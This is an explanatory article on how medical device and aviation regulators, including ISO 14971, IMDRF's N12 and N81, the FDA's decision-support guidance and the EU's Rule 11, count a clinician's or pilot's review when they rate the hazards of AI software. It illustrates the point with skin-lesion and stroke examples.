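# How regulators count human checks when they rate the hazards of AI in aviation and medicine

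## What does it mean to count a person as a safety barrier?

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft grade a product by how much harm it could do if it went wrong, and the grade determines how much evidence the maker must produce. When software gives advice, regulators also consider the doctor or pilot who reads the output and should catch its errors. An AI system that only advises therefore usually faces lighter requirements than one that acts by itself, even if both run the same model and make the same mistakes.

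*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal article on medical AI, describes a tool that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The doctor can look at the photograph and the tool's label before making a diagnosis. Suppose the tool labels a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as benign.

In one clinic, the label appears on a screen beside the photograph, the patient's history and last year's picture of the same spot. A wrong label can harm the patient only if the doctor gives it enough weight to skip a biopsy that the other facts would have prompted, or if those facts are misleading too. A neighbouring clinic has set up the same software to issue a recommendation, in this case no biopsy and another appointment in twelve months. There the doctor starts from a finished decision, and simply agreeing to it can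 lead to harm. The doctor may still study the photograph, but the procedure doesn't require it. At a nearby hospital, nobody reviews the result. The software files it, sends the patient a reassuring letter and closes the referral. After that, only a later event can stop the error, such as the patient coming back because the spot has grown.

The three places differ in how much else has to go wrong before the patient is harmed. The software is wrong equally often in all three, and a missed melanoma is equally dangerous.

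In practice, some systems make decisions themselves and ask for human input only in certain cases. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* names the main set-ups. With a "human in the loop", a member of staff reviews each output and decides whether and how to use it, as in the two clinics. With a "human on the loop", the software starts the action and staff review some of its actions afterwards. In "silent deployment", the software runs and logs its outputs but no decision-maker sees them, so a wrong output doesn't change anyone's care.

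### Hazard, harm and risk

In medicine, the standard vocabulary for this chain of events comes from *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971), which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019 and confirmed in March 2025. The standard sets out how manufacturers should find and control the dangers of their products, including software with a medical purpose that is not part of a hardware device ("software as a medical device").

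The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. Severity is the "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard", as the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes the standard. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

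Severity and probability are separate quantities. An untreated melanoma can kill whether the software misses one patient in a hundred or one in a million. The definition of risk uses the probability of *harm*, not the probability of a software error. Software that errs often can still carry a low risk if its errors rarely reach a patient, and the argument for counting the doctor's check depends on that possibility.

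The terms "hazard" and "harm" are hard to apply to wrong information, because a word on a screen cannot injure anyone directly. The Johner Institute gives the example of a bug that makes a program display the wrong medicine, which the patient takes and goes into allergic shock. The shock is the harm, but the bug, the wrong display and the wrong medicine are all potential sources of it. Any of them could therefore be the hazard, and risk-management teams argue about which to write down. The institute offers two conventions. A manufacturer can define the hazard as the last link before the patient's exposure (the wrong medicine) or as the device's outward malfunction (the wrong display).

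This choice changes the role of the person checking. A nurse who spots a bad display prevents the hazard if the hazard is the wrong medicine, but if the hazard is the display itself, it already exists and the nurse is a barrier between it and the harm. For advisory software, placing the hazard at the display is more useful because it separates what the product did from how people responded. The institute acknowledges a drawback: the patient is never exposed to the display, so the "hazardous situation" no longer strictly matches ISO's definition.

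The manufacturer's paperwork accounts for the person in the product's intended use, meaning the use the manufacturer has in mind, as described in its specifications, instructions and other information. (Aviation's counterpart is the "intended function".) According to ISO, the intended use typically includes the medical condition, the patients, the setting and the "user profile". If a manufacturer writes that a dermatologist will examine the lesion and take the classifier's label into account, the dermatologist becomes part of the safety argument. Rewriting the intended use to say that the software discharges patients would remove the dermatologist from that argument, possibly without any change to the classifier.

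The standard also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This includes misuse by professionals as well as lay users, and it can be unintentional. A doctor who gradually starts approving every recommendation without opening the photograph is arguably an example. If so, the manufacturer cannot leave this habit out of the risk analysis by blaming it on bad doctors.

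### Successive barriers

Engineers use the term "safety barrier" for whatever stands between an error and harm. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) defines barriers as measures of any kind, tangible or not, "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate" accidents and other unwanted events. Sklet also found that different industries had no common terminology for the idea, although laws and standards already required barriers. The definition is broad enough to include a guard rail, a checklist or a doctor, but the measure must be planned. A receptionist who happens to notice that a discharge letter looks odd helps the patient, but a safety assessment cannot count that check because nobody planned it.

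The best-known model of how barriers work together comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000). *Human error* describes high-technology systems as having many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as surgeons, pilots and control-room operators, and others are procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no damage. An accident happens when holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard through.

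Reason gives two sources for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. They include understaffing, time pressure and alarms that staff have learned to distrust. In the skin clinic, the doctor who approves a wrong recommendation commits an active failure, and the manager who scheduled forty lesions an hour created the latent condition behind it. *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) describes Reason's theory as one of barriers that break down or are absent at four levels of a system, only one of which is the unsafe act.

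In the model, the doctor is therefore both a slice of cheese and a source of holes. Reason still does not argue for removing people. Organisations with unusually good safety records, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear aircraft carriers, depend on staff who adapt to events that procedures don't cover, and Reason calls that variability one of a system's most important safeguards. This is the best general argument for keeping a person in the chain, but people's adaptability is harder to quantify than the reliability of a valve.

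Regulators and manufacturers nevertheless need something like a number, or at least a category. Credit is their acceptance that a barrier works, which permits a lower hazard rating or lighter requirements. The arithmetic behind it is simple. Take an invented case in which the software mislabels 5 in 100 melanomas and the doctor catches 9 out of 10 of the mislabelled ones. The doctor's miss rate, meaning the share of the machine's errors that the person fails to catch in time, is then 10%, and the melanomas that get past both make up

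0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

Without the doctor it would be 1 in 20. The tenfold improvement is what the credit stands for.

The 10% has to be the doctor's miss rate on the melanomas that the software got wrong, not on melanomas in general. If the photograph is blurred, or the tumour is of a rare pale kind, the doctor may well miss it for the same reason the software did. A common cause is a single fault or circumstance that defeats two safeguards at once. It can also be organisational. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, gives the example of cutbacks in refresher training, which can weaken every barrier that depends on the staff concerned.

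### What the person has to do

A person acting as a safety barrier must notice that something is wrong, decide correctly what to do, and act before the harm occurs. A pilot whose autopilot makes an unwanted control movement must notice the movement, work out that the autopilot is at fault and that disconnecting it is the right response, and regain control while there is still enough height. The dermatologist goes through the same steps, though they may take days.

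The barrier fails if the person fails at any one of the three steps, so it can be less reliable than any single step. A person who succeeds 95% of the time at each step, given success at the one before, gets through all three about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

Each step also has different requirements. Noticing requires information that does not come from the machine. A doctor who sees only the word "benign", with no photograph, has nothing to check it against, however skilled they are. Deciding takes competence in the task, including the rare cases. Acting takes time, authority and a working control. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, calls for qualified staff who can recognise unreliable output and who have the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off. Timing is the weak point of on-the-loop arrangements. A reviewer who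 finds the mislabelled melanoma a week after the letter went out has noticed the error and decided correctly, but by then the patient may have stopped worrying about the spot.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook what it fails to flag. It affects both what a person notices and what they decide, so they are more likely to fail when the machine does. The compliance guide also warns of confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their first impression. If a doctor already thought the lesion was harmless, a label that agrees does not serve as an independent second opinion.

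Primatech points out that even automated barriers rely on people to inspect, test and maintain them. The hospital that discharges patients automatically, for example, still needs someone to check that the camera is in focus.

### Four stages of automation

The distinction between software that "advises" and software that "acts" is coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation more finely, based on the steps a person goes through in handling information. A machine can take over, to a greater or lesser degree, acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, or carrying out the action.

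| Stage | Skin clinic | Cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A camera photographs the lesion | Sensors detect another aircraft on the runway |
| Analysing it | Software labels the lesion benign or malignant | A computer predicts a collision |
| Choosing | Software recommends a biopsy, or none | A display instructs the crew to abandon the landing |
| Acting | Software books the biopsy or closes the referral | The autopilot climbs away |

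The clinic that displays a label has automated the analysis, the one that displays a recommendation has also automated the choice, and the hospital with the automatic letter has automated the action as well. The human check comes after the last automated stage, so errors from earlier stages carry through to it. For example, a blurred photograph is an acquisition error, but the doctor may first see it as a confident recommendation two stages later.

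Researchers still sort medical AI this way. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review, applies the stages to establishing which medicines a newly admitted patient actually takes. Gathering the medication data is acquisition, identifying discrepancies is analysis, and resolving them is the choice. Updating the patient's list would count as action, which the review places outside the core task. Automatic insulin delivery systems are at the far end of the scale. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) classes them as controlling the body without any human decision-making.

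Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that frameworks like this one predict much about human performance, and challenge the belief that they help people design or operate highly automated systems. Their objection applies more to using the stages to predict how well a person will perform than to using them to describe what a product does. A regulator who knows that software recommends but does not act can tell where the doctor's check falls, but must get the miss rate from another source. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves caution that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A dermatologist who reviews a hundred labels is doing a different job from one who examines a hundred lesions, so the miss rate for examining lesions may not apply to reviewing labels.

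### What depends on the rating

Petersen and colleagues summarise medical device regulations as requiring a manufacturer to specify the intended use precisely, manage risk, verify and validate the product, and monitor it after sale. How much of this a product needs depends on its rating. Medical regulators rate software partly by whether its output informs a decision, drives it, or itself treats or diagnoses. Aviation authorities rate an aircraft's failures partly by what the crew can still do about them, and the rating determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the equipment. In both fields, a manufacturer may need less clinical evidence or a less rigorous development process if it can point to a competent person who could catch the product's errors. If that person catches fewer errors than the rating assumes, the product has had less scrutiny than its real risk required.

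Car makers state the human contribution more openly. Their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, bases the protection each hazard needs on severity, exposure and controllability, which concerns whether the driver or others involved could still avoid the harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that controllability becomes potentially problematic as an input once the vehicle has no driver. They also point out that safety assessments often cover only a defined set of operating conditions and implicitly rely on a human to stay within them, as when a pilot is expected to avoid extreme weather. Without a pilot, the machine has to enforce those limits itself.

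ISO 14971 defines risk only by probability and severity, with no separate entry for controllability, so a manufacturer that wants to count a doctor's check must include it in its estimate of one or the other. The standard also requires manufacturers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer, which benefits from a lower rating, therefore makes the first estimate of how much a doctor's check reduces risk.

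## How is medical software graded by whether it informs, drives or treats?

Older rules for medical device software dealt mostly with physical danger, such as how much energy a machine puts into the body or how invasive it is. A program that runs on an ordinary computer and only produces information has none of these properties, so regulators needed another way to rank it. In September 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, proposed one in *Software as a Medical Device*, usually called N12 after its document number. N12 grades such software by how much a medical decision depends on the software's output and how ill the patient is.

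N12 is a "possible framework", in the words of its title, and not a law. Its categories do not by themselves specify what evidence a manufacturer should produce. Even so, regulators in the European Union, China, Australia and Brazil say they have implemented N12, and those in the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea say they have partly implemented it (IMDRF, 2026).

### Tiers, situations and categories

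The manufacturer's statement of intended use places the product in one of three tiers. Software in the top tier, "treat or diagnose", provides information that leads to an immediate or near-term action. It may provide therapy, for instance by connecting to another device, or it may diagnose, screen for or detect a disease. Software in the middle tier "drives clinical management" by guiding the next test or treatment. It may help with a treatment or diagnosis, sort patients by urgency (triage) or pick up early signs of disease. Software in the lowest tier "informs clinical management" by setting out options or gathering relevant facts, and its output does not trigger an immediate or near-term action.

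The same statement classes the patient's situation as critical, serious or non-serious. A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The disease is life-threatening and needs major treatment, sometimes quickly, and the patient may be fragile, as children are. In a serious situation, the disease progresses moderately and is often curable. Accuracy still matters because an error could lead to a needless biopsy or lasting damage, but a delay would not normally kill or disable the patient. A non-serious situation involves a slow, predictable condition that needs only minor treatment.

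The tier and the situation together give the category:

| Role of the software's output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

Category IV means very high impact on the patient or public health, III high, II medium and I low. Each step right or down in the table lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. Less reliance on the software can therefore offset a more serious condition. For example, software that informs in a critical situation is in category II, and so is software that treats a non-serious condition. If a manufacturer claims uses in several situations, the highest category applies. N12 ranks products by "impact" alone, so the table doesn't show whether a lower category means less severe or less probable harm.

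### Stroke software in three categories

In an acute stroke, either a clot blocks an artery in the brain (ischaemic stroke) or a blood vessel bleeds (haemorrhagic stroke). A drug that dissolves clots can save brain tissue in an ischaemic stroke but make the bleeding worse in a haemorrhagic one. N12 gives the example of software that analyses brain images to tell the two apart, so that doctors can quickly choose the treatment. This software is in category IV because it diagnoses in a critical situation.

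IMDRF gives no lower-ranked versions of this product, but under its definitions the same image-analysis model could fall into category III. The manufacturer could no longer state that the software identifies the type of stroke. The intended use might instead be to mark areas of possible bleeding as an aid to a radiologist, or to move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist would have to read the scan and make the diagnosis from that reading and the patient's other findings.

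To be in category II, the software would have to stop pointing to a next step. It might show the patient's earlier scans, current medicines and the time since the first symptoms on one screen, and the manufacturer would state that the software neither identifies the type of stroke nor ranks patients by urgency. Staff would also have to avoid acting on it immediately. That is hard to ensure in an emergency department, where the stroke team may base a decision on anything on the screen within minutes. If the list of medicines omits a blood thinner, a doctor could give the clot-dissolving drug to a patient who should not have it.

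The product stays in category II or higher while the situation is critical, however it is worded. IMDRF's example for this cell of the table, a program that predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease, fits badly. IMDRF describes the program as detecting early signs of disease, which belongs to the "drive" tier, and the condition as not normally time-critical, which makes the situation "serious" rather than critical. The program is in category II either way, but the example suggests that the boundaries are hard to apply even for the regulators who drew them. The top two tiers also nearly overlap, since "detecting" a disease belongs to one and "identifying early signs" of it to the other.

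In two other N12 examples, software for skin lesions is in category IV if it maps a lesion's growth pattern to identify whether it is malignant, and in category III if it takes pictures or tracks growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses for the diagnosis. A classifier that displays "benign" beside a photograph could arguably be in either category, depending on which role its manufacturer claims for it.

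### Reliance is not autonomy

The three tiers reflect how much a decision depends on the software's information, not how much the software does on its own. A doctor reads the result of the category IV stroke software, decides on the treatment and orders the drug. Software that diagnoses is still in the top tier because the treatment depends on it having identified the right kind of stroke.

The top tier was narrower in an early draft. In slides from March 2014, IMDRF (2014) described it as information that serves as "primary or the only information (sole determinant)" for treating or diagnosing. The final version has no such condition, so a manufacturer cannot move its software out of the top tier just by pointing out that the doctor also has other information.

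Software that acts without any human check can rank below software that a specialist reviews. Under N12, a phone app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper is in category III, although nobody approves the tone first. The app ranks below the stroke software because IMDRF treats the sleeper's condition as serious and the stroke as critical. Skin software that diagnoses melanoma would be category IV whether it is used in a hospital that discharges patients automatically or in a clinic where a dermatologist reads every result.

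The framework excludes some of the most autonomous medical software. N12 does not cover software that drives or controls a hardware medical device, such as the code that runs an infusion pump's motors or a pacemaker's closed control loop. It does cover software that only supplies settings to a machine. For example, a program that plans radiation treatment for a particular tumour is in category III as an aid to treatment, even though a radiotherapy machine then uses its figures.

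### Where the human check enters

The table has no row or column for review by a doctor. Instead, the definitions of the tiers account for it, starting with "inform". Output in this tier does not lead to immediate action, so someone has time to compare it with other facts before it can hurt the patient. A manufacturer that moves a product for critical situations from "diagnose" to "inform" therefore lowers its category from IV to II.

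The human check also affects how the patient's situation is graded. In the definition of a serious situation, the lack of time pressure gives the user "an ability to detect erroneous recommendations", and the definition of a non-serious situation has a similar phrase. In a critical situation, the speed of the disease may affect the user's ability to reflect on the output. Software for less serious illnesses therefore gets a lower rating partly because a person has time to notice mistakes, and partly because errors about milder diseases do less damage with or without a human check.

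This reasoning is weak in places. Extra time does not help a doctor who has nothing to compare the output with. For non-serious situations, IMDRF says that users can detect errors because the treatment is normally non-invasive. Non-invasive treatment limits the damage from a wrong recommendation, but it's not clear why it would make the error easier to spot. The framework also counts the user's extra time twice. Software that informs in a serious situation is rated less hazardous once for its tier, because no immediate action follows, and again for its situation, because action isn't urgent.

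Lay users get less of this credit, which is the clearest case of the checker's competence changing the rating. If they use the software in a serious situation without support from specialised professionals, N12 treats the situation as critical. This raises the category from III to IV for diagnosis, from II to III for driving management and from I to II for informing.

IMDRF's examples do not visibly apply the rule. One is a program that helps patients with diabetes calculate their insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and planned exercise. IMDRF puts it in category II, as an aid to treatment in a serious situation. The user is a patient, so without professional support the rule would make it category III. IMDRF may have assumed that a clinic supervises the patient, but the example doesn't mention one. The sleep app has the same problem and would move from category III to IV.

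### Reliance and error detection outside the table

N12 lists sixteen examples of factors that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including how far the user relies on the output, whether the user can detect an erroneous output, and how transparent the software's inputs and methods are. IMDRF then reduces the list to the two factors in the table, reasoning that a statement of intended use can identify only some of the factors. The others remain important but do not affect the category.

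The category therefore reflects users' ability to detect errors only through an assumption about the type of situation. Nobody has to show that a particular product's users have that ability. For example, two invented stroke programs are both sold as aids to a radiologist, and both are wrong on 5 scans in 100. The first marks the suspected bleeding on the image, and radiologists catch nine in ten of its errors. The second gives only a percentage, and they catch four in ten. Radiologists therefore miss an error on 0.5% of scans with the first program (0.05 × 0.10) and on 3% with the second (0.05 × 0.60). Both programs are in category III, even though six times as many errors go uncaught with the second.

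One practical argument for leaving reliance out is that a manufacturer can say before launch what its product is for, whereas how much users rely on it depends on their training, their workload and how often the software has been right so far. Classifying a product by measured reliance would first require a study of users, and the result might differ between two hospitals. The intended use at least gives manufacturers and regulators the same starting point.

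Elsewhere in N12, IMDRF warns that users may not question inaccurate output if they lack the skill to operate the software or have grown used to it. It advises manufacturers to disclose the limits of their algorithms and data so that users can question the results. This advice applies after the product has its category, so a manufacturer that finds heavy over-reliance among users has a safety problem to fix, but the product does not necessarily move to a higher category.

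### What N81 added in 2025

In January 2025 the same working group completed IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, which supplements N12 and leaves the nine-cell table in place. EFPIA (2024), the European pharmaceutical industry federation, commented that some readers had taken the draft for a replacement, and the final text states that it isn't one. IMDRF's *SaMD Working Group Update* (2024) had named a new risk framework built on N81 as a future possibility. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026) still listed both N12 and N81, and the group was then working on plans for software changes.

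N81 also covers software inside hardware devices, and it describes products in much more detail. It treats autonomy as a separate feature with four degrees. Non-autonomous software produces output that the user considers when making a decision. Supervised software affects care without anyone's approval, but a person watches and can intervene. Conditionally autonomous software bypasses the user only for certain results, and fully autonomous software does so for all of them. Under N81, manufacturers should also consider how far users can evaluate the software's logic, whether they have enough time to review the basis for an output, and whether the software is a single point of failure.

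N81 gives the example of a program that searches health records for adults with prediabetes, an early stage on the way to diabetes, and shows clinicians the patients who score above a threshold. Clinicians review every patient the program flags and can catch false alarms, but they receive no notice of patients below the threshold, so they cannot correct the program when it misses someone with prediabetes. IMDRF nevertheless judges that the risks may not have a notably high impact, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same design would be far more worrying in stroke care if nobody read the scans that the software left unflagged.

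N81's hazards include delayed, inappropriate and erroneous information, and manufacturers should consider indirect as well as direct harm. Besides injury, IMDRF suggests counting a "reduction of effectiveness" as harm, an idea it takes from cybersecurity standards. In this sense, a program that introduces bias into a hospital's decisions has done harm even before anyone can identify an injured patient. N81's approach broadly supports the convention, discussed earlier, of treating an incorrect display as the hazard. The terms are still not quite settled, since N81 elsewhere calls an erroneous output a "hazardous situation" rather than a hazard.

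IMDRF notes that experts have no broadly agreed method for quantifying the probability that software fails. For estimating risk, it suggests setting that probability to 1 and, if possible, estimating the remaining probabilities from other factors. In the earlier skin-clinic example, this would raise the share of melanomas missed by both software and doctor from 0.5% to 10%, the doctor's miss rate. This is a deliberately pessimistic starting point, not a forecast. The estimate can then fall only because of what happens after the software errs, which for advisory software is largely the clinician's check, so an optimistic guess about the clinician's miss rate matters a great deal.

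N81 says manufacturers should categorise software before applying risk controls, so that they can't lower the category by adding safeguards. It's unclear whether this rule covers a human check such as a radiologist's review. The review should not lower the category if the manufacturer treats it as a safeguard, but it can affect the category if it is part of the intended use, because the category is based on the description of that use. IMDRF's sample statement of intended use has a space for how the output fits into the workflow and contributes to the final decision, so any manufacturer can describe the review there as part of the intended use. The statement at least shows the regulator what check the manufacturer assumes.

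IMDRF concludes in N81 that a trained user does not always mean fewer hazards either. N81 compares two versions of software that displays trends from a wearable monitor to people with heart failure. One is for patients only, and the other also shows the data to their healthcare provider. The provider's training may make some hazards less likely, but the second version must convey the information properly to two very different groups. N81 is more cautious on this point than the lay-user rule in N12, but it has no table of its own and doesn't say how many categories a given degree of autonomy or expertise should move the software up or down.

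More recent drafts are more specific about how the check can fail. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, lists automation bias, "verification fatigue" and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of AI-enabled devices. These risks may develop over time and escape detection in testing or early use, the draft cautions, so a category assigned before launch could not reflect them.

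The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a grid in August 2026, for discussion only, with autonomy on one axis. The other axis is the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* explains that the autonomy axis ranges from non-directive software, through software that directs an action and software that acts under a professional's supervision, to fully autonomous software. Stroke software whose output a doctor reads would therefore fall in a different cell from stroke software that starts treatment by itself, a separation that the N12 tiers don't guarantee. Covington notes that it isn't clear how the grid would map onto the FDA's existing device classes.

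## What do American and European device rules ask of software that a clinician can check?

N12 is not law, so manufacturers must still follow the binding rules wherever they sell their software. In the United States, Congress has excluded some advisory software from device regulation, provided that a health professional can review the reasons for its advice. The European Union has no such exclusion. Software that advises on an individual patient is normally a medical device there, and a clinician's involvement can at most lower its risk class.

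### The American exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 changed the legal definition of a medical device so that it no longer covers certain "clinical decision support" software. The exemption applies if the manufacturer intends the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart-monitor leads;
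2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to let those professionals independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

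Software must meet all four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, gives the agency's current interpretation of them.

The ban on images and signals excludes a lot of medical AI, whether or not a human checks its output. The earlier skin-lesion classifier is a device because it analyses a photograph taken for a medical purpose, and it remains one even if a dermatologist examines every photograph. Software that tells the two kinds of stroke apart on a brain scan is a device for the same reason. The FDA's only explanation is that it has regulated such products for many years.

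Whether a program can avoid regulation depends on the form of the data it uses. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. A program that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written report can avoid regulation because the report is information, but one that reads the scan itself cannot, because a scan is an image.

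Software that advises patients or their carers never qualifies, because the third criterion mentions only health professionals. The FDA also reads that criterion as covering options, such as a list of possible treatments, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive."

The law counts the human check when a clinician can independently review the software's output. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer name the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and tested. For each patient, the output should also show relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result.

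One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but they don't adequately disclose which facts it takes from the patient's record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The doctor has the skill and plenty of time to check the advice but lacks the information to do so, and the FDA therefore counts the program as a device.

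The exemption does not cover software that meets the criteria for the FDA's highest-risk device class, and the US health secretary can withdraw it from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Otherwise, the law gives full credit for the clinician's ability to check the software. Exempt software is not legally a device, so its manufacturer does not have to give the FDA any evidence that it works.

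### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. Although the statute stayed the same, the agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January.

The 2022 guidance was strict about software that gives a single answer. According to Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of that text, the FDA reasoned that automation bias may be more likely when users see one output instead of a list, because they are more likely to accept it without considering other information. Software that named one treatment therefore failed the third criterion, as did software that gave a patient's risk score for a particular disease.

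Software that gives a single specific output still fails the criterion under the 2026 guidance. However, the FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device requirements, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics is still legally a device, but its manufacturer can sell it without FDA review. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw this discretion if it sees a need, which would have been harder if it had declared that single outputs meet the criterion.

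The condition that only one option be appropriate for a patient is awkward to apply, because the doctor's check should establish whether that is true, and when the software is wrong, it isn't. In the 2026 text, the FDA still defines automation bias and warns that urgency makes it worse, but it has dropped the sentence linking the bias to single outputs. It cites no new evidence that doctors check a single recommendation as carefully as a list.

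The second change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, on recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), explains that the agency has removed this condition from the third criterion but still considers urgency under the fourth. The FDA's reason is that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive task. The condition fits better there, since time pressure affects whether the reader can check a recommendation, not whether it is a recommendation. The change has less effect than it appears to, because failing either criterion has the same result for manufacturers.

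The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
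| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

Gonzalez and Newberger note that it isn't clear where the boundary lies between "the next 24 hours" and "the future". They also read the 2026 text as asking for less detailed disclosure than before. The FDA now wants a summary of the method at a level suited to the user, and it warns against information overload. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short summary, but it may leave out the detail that would reveal an error.

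The guidance refers readers to N12 for more on risk categories, but a product's N12 category does not decide whether it is exempt. On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, sorts devices into four risk classes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes them as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Manufacturers of most class I devices can declare compliance themselves. From class IIa upwards, an independent "notified body" has to assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark and go on sale.

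Rule 11 of the Regulation assigns software to these classes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors the body is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

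Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that a decision based on its output could do to the patient, and it doesn't mention a clinician who reviews that output. A doctor's wrong decision can kill whether the doctor studied the output or merely accepted it. Read literally, the rule would put much purely advisory software for serious illnesses in class III.

The human check comes back in through guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national regulators chaired by the Commission. Its document MDCG 2019-11 interprets the higher classes as covering decisions that are "reasonably likely" to cause the harm if the software's information is wrong. It also converts the N12 tiers and situations into European classes:

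| Role of the software's output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

N12's two lowest categories both become class IIa in Europe, so a manufacturer can't lower the class of a product for a serious condition by moving it from "drive" to "inform". But for critical conditions, software that diagnoses is in class III, while software that only informs is two classes lower, even though a wrong decision could be just as deadly.

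MDCG's guidance puts software that lists and ranks chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA gene mutation in class IIa, because the software informs the management of a critical disease. A poor choice of chemotherapy can contribute to a death, so this low class makes sense only if someone is likely to notice a bad ranking before it affects treatment. MDCG describes its table as illustrative and its guidance as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means.

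Another pair of examples shows more clearly how a human check lowers the class. Software that delivers cognitive therapy and adjusts it according to its own diagnostic feedback is in class III, under a separate rule for closed-loop systems. If a specialist instead chooses the therapy after seeing the software's result, and the description is otherwise the same, MDCG puts the software two classes lower, in class IIa.

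The tier names can mislead. For example, one phone app detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician. MDCG counts the app as driving management, and therefore as class IIb, because the information is meant to guide the diagnosis.

MDCG revised the guidance in June 2025 without changing this basic approach. The May 2025 draft of MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) keeps the table and calls a clear intended purpose "paramount". OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) likewise advises companies that the class depends almost entirely on what they claim the software does, not on how it works.

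### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025, the Commission proposed new wording for Rule 11 as part of a wider simplification of the device rules. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that a Commission official said the change was meant to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid unnecessarily high classes. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The existing rule applies unless Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

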